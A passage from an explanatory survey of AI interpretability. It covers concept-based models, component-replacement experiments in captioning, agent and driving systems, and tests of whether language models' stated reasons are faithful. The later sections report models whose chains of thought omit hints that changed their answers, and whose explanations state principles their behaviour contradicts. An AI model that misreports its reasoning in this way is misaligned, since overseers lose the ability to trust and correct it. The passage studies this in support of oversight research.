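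Engineers can also restrict the input to each part of the network. If the "pedestrian" output could depend only on pedestrians and the "red light" output only on traffic lights, the intended mapping would be the only one of the 27 left. In a street scene, another component must first separate the objects, and it makes its own errors. Marconato and colleagues list ten strategies against shortcuts. Researchers had tried four of them on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, and none prevented all shortcuts.

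When shortcuts remain, a system can at least flag the concepts that are less trustworthy. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and encourages each to learn a different shortcut. Their outputs agree on concepts that the task determines and disagree on the others. In the driving example, they would agree about green lights and disagree about pedestrians and red lights. The disagreements show engineers where labels would be most useful, but the method doesn't correct any concept, and training several networks takes more computation than training one.

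Expressing such uncertainty takes more than a separate probability for each concept. Suppose the evidence shows that there is either a pedestrian or a red light, and a network gives each a probability of 50 per cent. If the rule treats the two as independent, it gives a 25 per cent probability that neither is present, and so some probability of driving on, even though the evidence shows that the car should stop. A shortcut-aware network must therefore represent how its concepts depend on one another, which requires more computation.

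### Concept scores that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models, which a group led by Pang Wei Koh introduced in 2020, are trained with concept labels from the start. One network predicts a set of named concepts, and a second predicts the final output from those concepts alone. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the output. If the second step is a weighted sum of the concepts, you can see how much each one contributed to the output.

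Even correctly labelled concepts can carry information beyond what their names describe, a problem known as leakage. It can arise because the first network usually passes on scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a car's detector scores every pedestrian above 0.9, but has learned to give 0.92 to people walking towards the road and 0.98 to people walking away. The planner, trained jointly with it, has learned to brake harder at 0.92. The detector would pass an accuracy check, since both scores correctly indicate a pedestrian. But the explanation "braked because of a pedestrian" omits the direction of movement, which determined how hard the car braked. If an engineer raised the score to 1.0 to make the car more cautious, it might brake less.

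To look for leakage, the engineer could round every score to 0 or 1 before the planner receives it. If the car then drives worse, the decimals contained useful information. This might be legitimate, because a score of 0.6 can express real doubt about whether the object is a person, which is useful to the planner. The engineer would need further tests to establish what the decimals mean.

Leakage and reasoning shortcuts need different checks. Comparing reported concepts with labels reveals a shortcut, because the reports are wrong for some scenes. The same comparison can miss leakage, which can persist even when every report is right.

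### A language model built around named concepts

A general language model needs far more concepts than a driving model does, because it has to write about almost any subject. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to build a bottleneck with more than 33,000 concepts. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which means it learned to write by filling in hidden words.

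The developers first needed text with concept labels. They used an existing language model to tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of training text. Steerling-8B then learned to predict these concepts along with the words. A concept module, with about 4 per cent of the parameters, sits between the main network and the step that chooses the next token. The score of each possible token $y$ is a sum,

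$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a residual that no named concept explains. Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 6, of which "football" contributes 3, "news reporting" 1 and the residual 2. Removing "football" would reduce the score to exactly 3. The attributions that Bilodeau and colleagues criticised could not support such a prediction in general, but here the final step is known to be a sum.

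The model can also attribute its output to input words by hiding a word and measuring how the score changes. Its training included hidden words, so this method avoids a weakness of ordinary deletion tests. Finally, the model can retrieve training texts that it represents in a similar way to its output. Madsen and colleagues note that this similarity doesn't prove that those texts influenced the output.

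They judge faithfulness by five conditions. The concepts must be part of the computation, the attribution must predict what happens when someone changes a concept or an input, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. Each concept's name must describe what the concept represents, and the concepts must account for a large enough share of the prediction, with the residual reported. For concept contributions, the first two conditions follow from the sum, so establishing them requires no experiment.

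The last two conditions depend on what the model has learned. The developers measured how accurately it predicted concepts, how well its internal representations matched the concepts' names, and how much of each prediction went through concepts instead of the residual. All these measures improved as the developers increased the computing power for training a thousandfold. This suggests that larger models need not be harder to read, although the developers chose the measures themselves.

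The labels are a weaker point. A language model checked them by rating each label's relevance to its passage from 1 to 5, and any rating of 2 or more counted as a success. Marconato and colleagues warn that large models used as annotators can get even basic concepts wrong, and a network trained on wrong labels would reproduce the errors under convincing names. Because a language model can write a fluent label for an incoherent group of texts, Madsen and colleagues ran a separate study of whether people would recognise the same concepts independently. Leakage also remains possible, although training discourages it. In their example, a concept named "sports" also encodes gender, so the name is incomplete even though the concept's contribution to the output is exact.

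The concept module appears to reduce performance only modestly. When the developers trained models with and without it, those with it performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with computing power. Steerling-8B also came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The first comparison is better evidence of how readability affects performance, because the second mixes the effects of the concepts and of less training. Neither covers the largest current models, for which the developers only project that the module's share of parameters would fall below 1 per cent.

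Madsen and colleagues use these results to argue against post-hoc methods in general. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so it need not produce the structure that such methods look for. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into supposedly meaningful features, find different features when trained from different random seeds. On some tests, random versions of these tools did as well as trained ones. Two models with the same accuracy can also receive contradictory explanations for the same input.

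This argument shows that post-hoc explanations come without a guarantee, not that they are wrong, and Madsen and colleagues accept that each method can succeed in principle. Their own guarantee covers only the step from concepts to output, and they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. An investigator who asks why "football" was active can find out which input words mattered, but the computation that connects those words to the concept takes place in the main network, which contains most of the parameters and still needs post-hoc methods to explain it.

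## Experiments that change one component at a time

Comparing an intermediate output with labels shows whether it is correct, but not whether later components use it or how much the system would improve if the output were better. An engineer can test both directly by changing one component or its output, leaving the others as they are, and running the system again.

### Repairing a captioning system by hand

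In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues changed one component at a time in a pipeline that captions photographs. Its three components were trained separately. A visual detector selects words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what it finds in the image and gives each word a score. A language model turns the words into the 500 most likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and selects one.

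Building a better detector to see whether it helps would be expensive, so Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to imitate one. For each of 1,000 images, workers added missing objects and activities to the detector's list and removed wrong ones, and the rest of the pipeline ran on the corrected list. Workers repaired the language model by marking captions that were badly worded or described unlikely situations, which the pipeline then discarded. They repaired the reranker by choosing the best of its top ten captions. Workers also rated the final captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if a majority gave it 4 or 5.

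| Components repaired | Satisfactory captions (%) | Gain (percentage points) | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | | |
| Detector | 68.0 | 10.2 | 18 |
| Language model | 59.3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Reranker | 73.6 | 15.8 | 27 |
| All three | 86.9 | 29.1 | 50 |

The paper reports improvements of 18, 3 and 27 per cent for the three components, relative to the original 57.8 per cent. Repairing the reranker therefore produced 158 more satisfactory captions per 1,000 images, not 270. The system's designers had wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Their mistake is a good reason to run the experiment even when the designers know the system well.

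However, the ranking depends on what counts as a repair. Workers could delete the language model's captions but not write new ones. In one image the detector correctly listed a horse, but none of the generated sentences described the unusual scene, so deleting sentences could not help. A language model that could describe unusual scenes might have gained much more than 1.5 points. The reranker had an advantage because no later component could spoil its repair, and because humans chose the captions that humans would then rate. Even so, for 19.2 per cent of images most workers found no suitable caption among the top ten. Repairing all three components partly overcame this limit, because the earlier repairs gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

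### Entangled components and repairs that backfire

Tracing one bad caption to a single component is harder than comparing averages. For one photograph, the system wrote "a blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model then built an implausible sentence around the word. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) points out that this sentence ranked only 108th of the model's 500 captions. The reranker chose it anyway, despite the low score for "blender". All three components made mistakes, and a better output from any of them might have prevented the caption. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement. The components influence one another and their responsibilities overlap, so nobody can judge one without considering the others.

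Another photograph shows a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption was "a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The correction removed "computer" and set the score of every remaining word to 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although the picture contained no person. Nushi and colleagues explain that a bear in glasses was unlikely under the language model, so the model added a person wearing them. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the score for "glasses" mattered, since it had risen from 0.63 to 1.0. The correction changed both the list and the scores, so the example can't show which change made the caption worse.

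This is a non-monotonic error: improving one component makes the whole system worse. It also appears faintly in the averages. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's lists, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent. When they corrected only the objects, it rose to 69.1 per cent, slightly more than when they corrected both. The fall, and the gap between correcting objects and correcting both, are each about ten images in 1,000 and could be due to chance, but the teddy bear example shows that the effect is real in individual cases.

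Kästner and colleagues trace both problems to the lack of specifications. They compare the captioning system with tax software, in which one component computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the second component is not at fault, because it followed its specification. Fixing the first component can't make a correct return incorrect. But there is no specification for which sentence a language model should write when it receives "blender" with a score of 0.57. An investigator can show that a different output would have changed the result, but must rely partly on judgement to decide whether the component should have produced it.

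### When neither repair helps alone

Suppose the captioning system fails on unusual scenes because the detector misses an object and the language model would reject the correct sentence even if the object were listed. Repairing either component alone doesn't help, but repairing both raises the share of satisfactory captions by 10 percentage points. An engineer who tests one repair at a time will see no benefit from either and may conclude that the system can't be improved.

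Shapley values avoid this mistake. If the engineer repairs the detector first, it adds 0 and the language model then adds 10. In the other order, the language model adds 0 and the detector adds 10. Each component's average is 5. But the shares would also be 5 each if the two repairs were interchangeable, so that either one alone gained all 10 points:

| Measure for each component | Both repairs needed | Either repair enough |
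|---|---|---|
| Gain from repairing it alone | 0 | 10 |
| Loss from undoing its repair after repairing both | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 |

The first two rows distinguish the cases, so engineers should report the underlying results along with the shares.

In the captioning experiment, interactions between repairs added little on average. The three single repairs gained a total of 27.5 points, and the joint repair gained 29.1. However, an average can hide interactions that help with some images and hurt with others. Nushi and colleagues also report only five of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the three pairs needed to compute exact Shapley values.

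### Swapping the modules of language-model agents

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply Shapley values to language-model agents, using a benchmark called CapaBench. Their agent has four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection on failed attempts. A small model, Llama 3 8B, runs all four by default. A stronger model replaces it in every possible combination of modules, which gives $2^4=16$ versions of the agent. A module counts as "absent" when Llama runs it, so every combination is a working agent.

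The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, show how much the shares depend on the task. The last four columns are Shapley values in percentage points, which add up to the difference between the two scores, apart from rounding.

| Task | Score, all Llama (%) | Score, all Claude (%) | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 5.5 | 85.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
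| Robot cooperation | 8.9 | 92.6 | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |
| Operating-system commands | 1.0 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |

A better action module accounts for most of the gain in theorem proving but little of the gain on operating-system tasks, where reasoning matters most. No single figure can describe a module's importance, because it depends on the task.

Yang and colleagues also used the Shapley values to predict which mixture of models would work best. The predicted mixture beat every agent built on a single model on four of seven tasks and equalled the best one on two. On mathematics it scored 83.8 per cent, while an agent that used Qwen 2.5 for every module scored 86.6. The values are a useful guide to choosing components, but they don't guarantee the best combination, because a module's average contribution may differ from its contribution alongside particular other modules.

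On algebra problems, accuracy fell and then rose as Claude took over more modules. Giving Claude only the planning module reduced accuracy from 21.6 to 18.4 per cent, a 3.2-point loss that the paper mistakenly describes as an improvement. When Claude ran the action module as well, accuracy rose to 63.2 per cent. Llama may have been unable to carry out Claude's plans, though the figures alone can't confirm this.

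The values also change with the default model. Yang and colleagues repeated the robot task with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default and checked whether pairs of models kept the same order for each module. The order held in 92 per cent of pairs for reasoning and 86 per cent for action, but only 72 per cent for planning and 58 per cent for reflection. Random orders would agree in about half the pairs, so the reflection ranking is weak evidence about the models themselves.

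The number of runs needed to compute exact values grows quickly with the number of modules. Sixteen versions of the agent, each attempting about 1,500 tasks once, would need 24,000 runs for every model tested. Ten modules would give 1,024 versions. Baidu's driving system Apollo, which Kästner and colleagues use as an example, combines 18 learned models and would give 262,144 versions. Testing only single replacements takes 19 versions of Apollo, including the original, and adding every pair brings the total to 172. Testing 172 versions is feasible and would reveal the case above in which two repairs work only together, but not a case that requires three.

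Investigators can also test only a sample of the combinations. *SkillShapley* (2026) estimates the value of each step in an agent's written procedure within a fixed number of runs. It notes that most existing estimators suit settings where evaluating a combination takes little compute, whereas each new version of an agent has to carry out its tasks again. These values are averages over many tasks, so to explain why a particular run failed, an investigator has to replay it with a suspected step changed.

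### Whether driving planners use what they detect

In a jointly trained driving system, the same kind of experiment can test whether the planner depends on the objects and lanes that the system detects. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, experimented with VAD, which detects objects and maps the road before it plans a path. They compared VAD's planned path over the next three seconds with the path the human driver took in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They also trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration, heading angle and a driving command such as "turn left".

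| System and input | Detection score | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 45.5 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| VAD, blank camera images | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| VAD, normal images, reported speed halved | 45.5 | 3.19 | 1.71 |
| VAD, normal images, reported speed zero | 45.5 | 6.16 | 7.98 |
| Ego-MLP, no images | | 0.35 | 0.37 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, but its planned path was only 9 centimetres less accurate on average. False speeds changed the path far more, even with normal images. Any planner needs the car's speed, so part of this sensitivity is reasonable. But Ego-MLP matched VAD's path error without using camera images. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to the data, since the car drives straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of nuScenes and can usually keep its current motion.

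VAD may still use its cameras despite these results. On a straight road, the images and the car's motion may carry much the same information, so removing one would have little effect. The rise in collisions also suggests that the cameras matter in a minority of scenes. Li and colleagues added map detection to a simple planner of their own. Its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent in turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight roads, so an average over mostly straight roads would hide the benefit in turns.

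Later experiments found a similar pattern in other systems. Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025), in *MAP*, masked the outputs of one component at a time in UniV2X, a driving system that also receives data from outside the car. The average path error stayed between 3.43 and 3.46 metres when they masked tracking, the map or motion prediction. They call the performance loss marginal, but the average collision rate rose from 0.34 to 0.74 per cent without tracking or without motion prediction, and to 0.44 per cent without the map. The rates move in steps of about 0.15 percentage points, which implies about 675 test cases. At the longest time horizon, collisions therefore rose from about four to seven or eight. These counts are too small to establish the size of the effect, but they also give little reason to call the components unnecessary.

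In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the test more precise by removing one detected object at a time. For each of 4,016 objects in 81 scenes, they erased the object's internal record in SparseDrive, a trained driving system, and reran only the planning component. They judged an object's relevance by its type, the detector's confidence, and whether it was in the car's path or about to collide with the car. Removing a relevant object changed the plan by 4.6 per cent on average, 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. SparseDrive's planner therefore uses its detections and relies mostly on the relevant ones.

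However, the most influential irrelevant object in each scene changed the plan by 4.8 per cent on average, about as much as a typical relevant object. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because it compares the largest of many values in a scene with an average. Even so, a planner that usually responds to the right objects can depend heavily on a wrong one in a particular scene. When Guo and colleagues hid the suspicious objects from the planner, the path error changed by only 7 centimetres, so the usual measure of accuracy barely reflects this dependence.

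*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered driving models' internal predictions of what nearby vehicles would do. In three models trained by different methods, the plan changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases, so the planners used these predictions in some situations but not others. The experiment used a decoder to read the plan, so it does not directly show how the car's driving would change. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that planning depended much more weakly on camera images in a driving agent built on a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The paper replaced the images with contradictory scenes and also removed them altogether, and concluded that the agent's planning was "effectively visually inert".

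Other designs appear to depend more on perception. *Perception in Plan* (2025) reports that removing any of the planner's links to its perception features lowers driving performance, and that removing the link to the overhead view of the road lowers it most. *P3Nav* (2026) reports substantial losses after removing any perception or prediction module from a system for robots that follow spoken or written directions. In such comparisons, researchers usually train each reduced version from scratch. If they did so here, the results describe the newly trained systems and not the original one, as in remove-and-retrain tests.

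### What a displayed detection proves

Many driving systems can draw the detected cars, people and lanes on a screen. The experiments above show that a passenger cannot safely infer from this display why the car acted, even when it brakes with a pedestrian on the screen and the reason seems obvious. VAD's path hardly changed when its detections disappeared, and SparseDrive's plan sometimes depended on an object that should not have mattered.

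In some designs, the planner does not receive the displayed detections. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) trains perception, prediction and planning side by side. All three use the same internal features of the scene, and none depends on another's output. According to Weng and colleagues, engineers can switch modules off while the car is running to speed up its computation. As with any decoder, a pedestrian on the screen does not prove that the planner used that information. The object list in such a car is a post-hoc explanation, even though it comes from inside the system and resembles the list that a pipeline passes to its planner.

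In the running example, an investigator could remove the unknown object from the car planner's input, or relabel it as a person, and rerun the planner on the recorded scene. If the plan changed, that would be evidence that the object's entry belongs in the explanation. If the plan stayed the same, the investigator would still need to check for interchangeable causes, like obstacles 1 and 3 in the simulated crash that Yaacov and colleagues analysed.

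Access to the system's internal records is a bigger obstacle to this kind of audit than computation, because a regulator or an insurer would have to obtain those records from the manufacturer. Guo and colleagues' whole audit took minutes on a single graphics card, since they computed the detections once and reran only the planner. A manufacturer that offers detections as reasons for the system's decisions could reasonably be asked for the results of removing them, including in scenes with turns, hazards and failures.

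### Unfamiliar inputs and retrained systems

Replacing a component's output can put the system in a state it would never reach by itself, as can deleting part of an image. The corrected teddy bear list had a score of 1.0 for every word, which a real detector would rarely produce. A blank image, or an object record filled with zeros, may be just as unlike a planner's usual inputs. SparseDrive normally carries information from one moment to the next, but Guo and colleagues reset this memory for every scene to keep the tests independent.

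Engineers can reduce the problem by using replacements that could occur in practice, such as the output of an older detector or a list from a similar scene. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the human corrections, since no real component will be perfect. This gives a more realistic estimate of an improvement's benefit, and it may reveal that a partial repair does harm where a complete one would help.

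The effects of replacing a component may also change once the other components adapt. Kästner and colleagues note that a model may learn to compensate for common mistakes in its input. Suppose a car's planner has learned to brake early for unknown objects because many of them turn out to be pedestrians. If a better detector labels the pedestrians correctly, most of the remaining unknown objects will be bins and trailers, and the planner will brake for them unnecessarily. An experiment that replaced only the detector would appear to show that the better detector makes the car worse. Retraining the planner on the new detector's output could make the car better than it was originally.

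Leaving the other components unchanged helps an investigator who wants to know why a car crashed, because the results must apply to the exact version that was driving. But an engineer choosing what to improve next should retrain the other components before deciding that a repair failed, since they may need to adapt to it.

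## Checking language models' stated reasons against behaviour and internal activity

A conventional planner outputs a path without giving reasons. If engineers replace it with a large language model, an investigator can ask why the car drove on and get an answer in English, called a self-explanation. The model generates this answer like any other text, by choosing words that are likely to follow the words so far, and nothing in this process guarantees that the answer describes the computation that produced the path. Like the driving captions trained on annotators' guesses, a self-explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

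The same doubt applies to chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model takes its own earlier words as input. In a group of agents, the text may also reach the next agent and can shape what that agent does, even if the stated reasons misdescribe what the first agent did. An investigator therefore needs to check whether the stated reasons accurately describe what caused the output, and separately whether changing them would change the system's behaviour.

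### Hints that the reasons leave out

The simplest check is to change one factor in the input and see whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention that factor. Researchers have often used hints for this. They might add a note suggesting that the answer is C to each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. If the model switches to C on 200 of them and its reasons mention the note in 60 of those cases, the reasons disclosed the hint's influence 30 per cent of the time. In the other 140 cases, the reasons would contain only arguments about the subject, so a reader could not tell that the note had changed the answer.

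In 2023, Turpin and others found that hidden cues could change language models' answers while their chains of thought gave other reasons for the new answers. In 2025, two groups extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Chua and Evans found that these models mentioned the cues more often than ordinary models did. A group at Anthropic found that reasoning models still often failed to mention cues they had used.

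The test has become less useful as models have improved. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that newer models follow such cues less often, which leaves few changed answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. A model that ignores the cues may still give unfaithful reasons for its ordinary answers.

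### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Mayne and colleagues instead measure simulatability on pairs of similar questions. The model under test might read a short patient profile, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. The researchers pick a second real patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two features. Another language model, the predictor, sees both profiles and the first answer, and guesses what the model under test will say about the second patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

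Language models can often guess such answers from general knowledge, as the evaluation of FAX showed. Mayne and colleagues therefore count only the improvement, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct guesses with or without the explanation. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to about 82.1 per cent. The explanations therefore delivered 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or 34.7 per cent.

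The experiment covered 18 models, five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which included medical diagnoses, incomes, employee departures and moral dilemmas. These are some of the results, averaged over the predictors:

| Model explained | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) | Normalised gain (%) | All five predictors wrong with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
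| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Every model's explanations helped on average. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with each increase in size, but the commercial models showed no such trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no clear difference. The explanations that the Qwen models wrote for users also helped more than their raw chain of thought, even though the chain of thought was about five times as long.

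The gain varied much more between subjects, from 42.8 per cent for diabetes to 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although its stated principle would lead anyone to predict that it would let the vehicle continue.

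Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it, as in the last column of the table. Some of those guesses might have been wrong without the explanation, so the column probably overstates the harm the explanations did. There was little sign that the misleading explanations concealed social bias. In the income dataset, they were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age, but were more common when the two people differed in education.

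### What a model's own account adds

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped the predictor slightly more in all five families. The difference was largest for GPT-5 models, where the gain was 35.9 per cent with self-explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements, and smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0 and 33.2 per cent. The replacements therefore produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain from self-explanations.

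One example shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's combined her low salary, junior position, age and education. The models disagreed about a similar employee who had more education and had worked there longer. All five predictors guessed each model's answer for this second employee correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other's.

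Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. But the explanations may reveal only a model's general tendencies, such as giving weight to time in the job. The same trained weights produce the answer and the explanation, so a model could reveal these tendencies without inspecting the computation behind a particular answer. Information about either the tendencies or the computation would help an engineer predict the component's behaviour, but an investigator would need information about the computation to learn what happened in a particular run.

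The tests also used yes-or-no questions in which the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure to free text, which is most of what language-model agents produce, is an open problem. They add that an average gain may not be enough for safety-critical uses, which need worst-case guarantees.

### Random variation and sensitivity to wording

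Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues are more sceptical in their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026). They argue that self-explanations are highly plausible but questionably faithful, and that most existing tests can't settle whether they are faithful. One reason is that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose the model in the hint example changes its answer to C on 3 per cent of questions even without a hint. About 30 of the 200 switches would then have happened anyway, and the reasons given in those cases would not have left out any influence from the hint.

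Language models can also react to small changes in wording, such as a missing comma, so a model may treat two questions differently even if they look equivalent to a researcher. Even asking for an explanation can change the answer it is supposed to explain. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that deleting words may leave the answer unchanged because the model relies on what it learned in training, and that artificial edits may contain patterns a model can exploit. They recommend repeating runs and separately measuring how sensitive the model is to its prompt.

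Some of these objections apply less strongly to Mayne and colleagues' experiment, which used real cases instead of artificial edits. They also ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain that a perfect predictor of each model's most common answer would achieve. This was 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured gains were about 35 per cent. Random variation therefore accounts for roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100 per cent and a seventh of Gemma's. Three versions of the prompt for Qwen 3 32B gave gains between 26.3 and 29.9 per cent, but they differed only in the role assigned to the model, such as doctor or oncologist, so they don't show how a missing comma would affect the gain.

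The papers disagree more directly about self-knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the process that generates their outputs. The small but consistent advantage of self-explanations is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because the explanations carried information that other models did not supply, but it doesn't show that any single explanation is accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, or using them to put the results of more faithful methods into plain language. They also accept that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe.

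### Looking for the stated reasons inside the model

Behavioural tests treat the language model as a black box. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, compare explanations with the model's internal activity instead. Their method has three steps. An auxiliary language model extracts the concepts that an explanation names as important. The researchers then test whether each concept is present in, or affects, selected internal values of the model. The faithfulness score is the share of the named concepts that pass:

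$$F=\frac{\text{named concepts that pass the internal test}}{\text{all named concepts}}.$$

They first applied the method to questions that require two steps, such as naming the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The first step gives Ingmar Bergman, and the second gives Sweden. If the model's explanation names Bergman, the method translates the model's internal values from just after it has read "Persona" into words. The explanation counts as faithful if those words include his name.

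For correct answers, the share of faithful explanations ranged from 48.4 per cent for the smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, to 68.8 per cent for the largest, with 27 billion. The models answered only 7 to 22 per cent of the questions correctly. Even for those questions, the method found the right intermediate answer inside the model only 48 to 65 per cent of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes go straight from the film to the country through a learned association. An explanation that gives both steps would then describe reasoning the model did not do. Alternatively, the intermediate answer might be present in a form or place that the method missed.

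As with any decoder, finding "Bergman" does not prove that the model used it. A second version of the method comes closer to a causal test. For news articles and legal documents, Bhan and colleagues estimated an internal direction for each concept from texts with and without it. They then subtracted increasing amounts of that direction from the model's internal values and measured how the probability of the predicted category changed. The printed formula assigns importance to concepts whose removal makes the prediction more likely. This is presumably a sign error, since removing an important supporting concept should make the prediction less likely.

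On correctly classified news articles, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model averaged 96.0 per cent, but the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 74.0 per cent. On legal documents, the three Gemma models scored between 53.0 and 58.9 per cent, while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 94.8 per cent. Larger models were not consistently more faithful, and a score on one task is a poor guide to the score on another.

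A more basic limitation is that the score covers only the concepts an explanation names. If a model gave the traffic behind as its only reason for driving on, and the traffic did affect the decision, the explanation would score 100 per cent even though it doesn't mention the wrong label. The score would also miss an unmentioned hint. The method examines a few positions in the text, and its second version examines only concepts from a list prepared in advance. Bhan and colleagues tested open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, whose internal values anyone can inspect. An engineer who uses a commercial model through a paid interface usually can't see these values, and so can't apply the method.

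### Tracing circuits and reading unspoken content

Circuit tracing starts from the model's computation instead of its explanation, so it can find causes the explanation omits. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, replaces parts of a language model with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. Researchers then trace how this replacement model gets from the input words to the output for one prompt, and draw the steps as a graph. In the *Persona* example, such a graph could show whether the model reaches "Sweden" through a feature for Bergman, directly, or both ways.

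The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to intervene on the original model to check that it works in the same way. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that such graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and their published examples came from these successes. The researchers themselves judged what was satisfying, and the figure is a share of prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the model they understood. An investigator using the method to explain a single crash would probably not get a satisfactory account. The researchers did sometimes find steps in a model's internal reasoning that were not clear from its response, as a check on stated reasons needs to do.

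In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a new technique, the Jacobian lens, to identify what they call the J-space, the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The researchers found through interventions that the J-space affects performance on reasoning tasks. When they prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

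This could help to check a stated reason. If the representation of a car behind were active in the J-space while the model wrote only about the object ahead, the investigator would have grounds to test whether the traffic had influenced the decision. An inactive representation would prove much less, because a learned habit that acted outside the J-space could change a decision without appearing in it. Anthropic reports that the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, including fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the work by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), notes that the J-space is also confined to a band of intermediate layers.

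Neither method therefore gives a complete account to compare with a model's stated reasons. In language models built around named concepts, such as Steerling-8B, part of the computation is readable by design, but asking an existing model for its reasons doesn't make its computation readable.

### Driving models that state a reason and output a path

Some recent driving systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write a reason such as "nudge right due to the stopped truck", and then output a path, so researchers can compare the words with the action directly. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did so for four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

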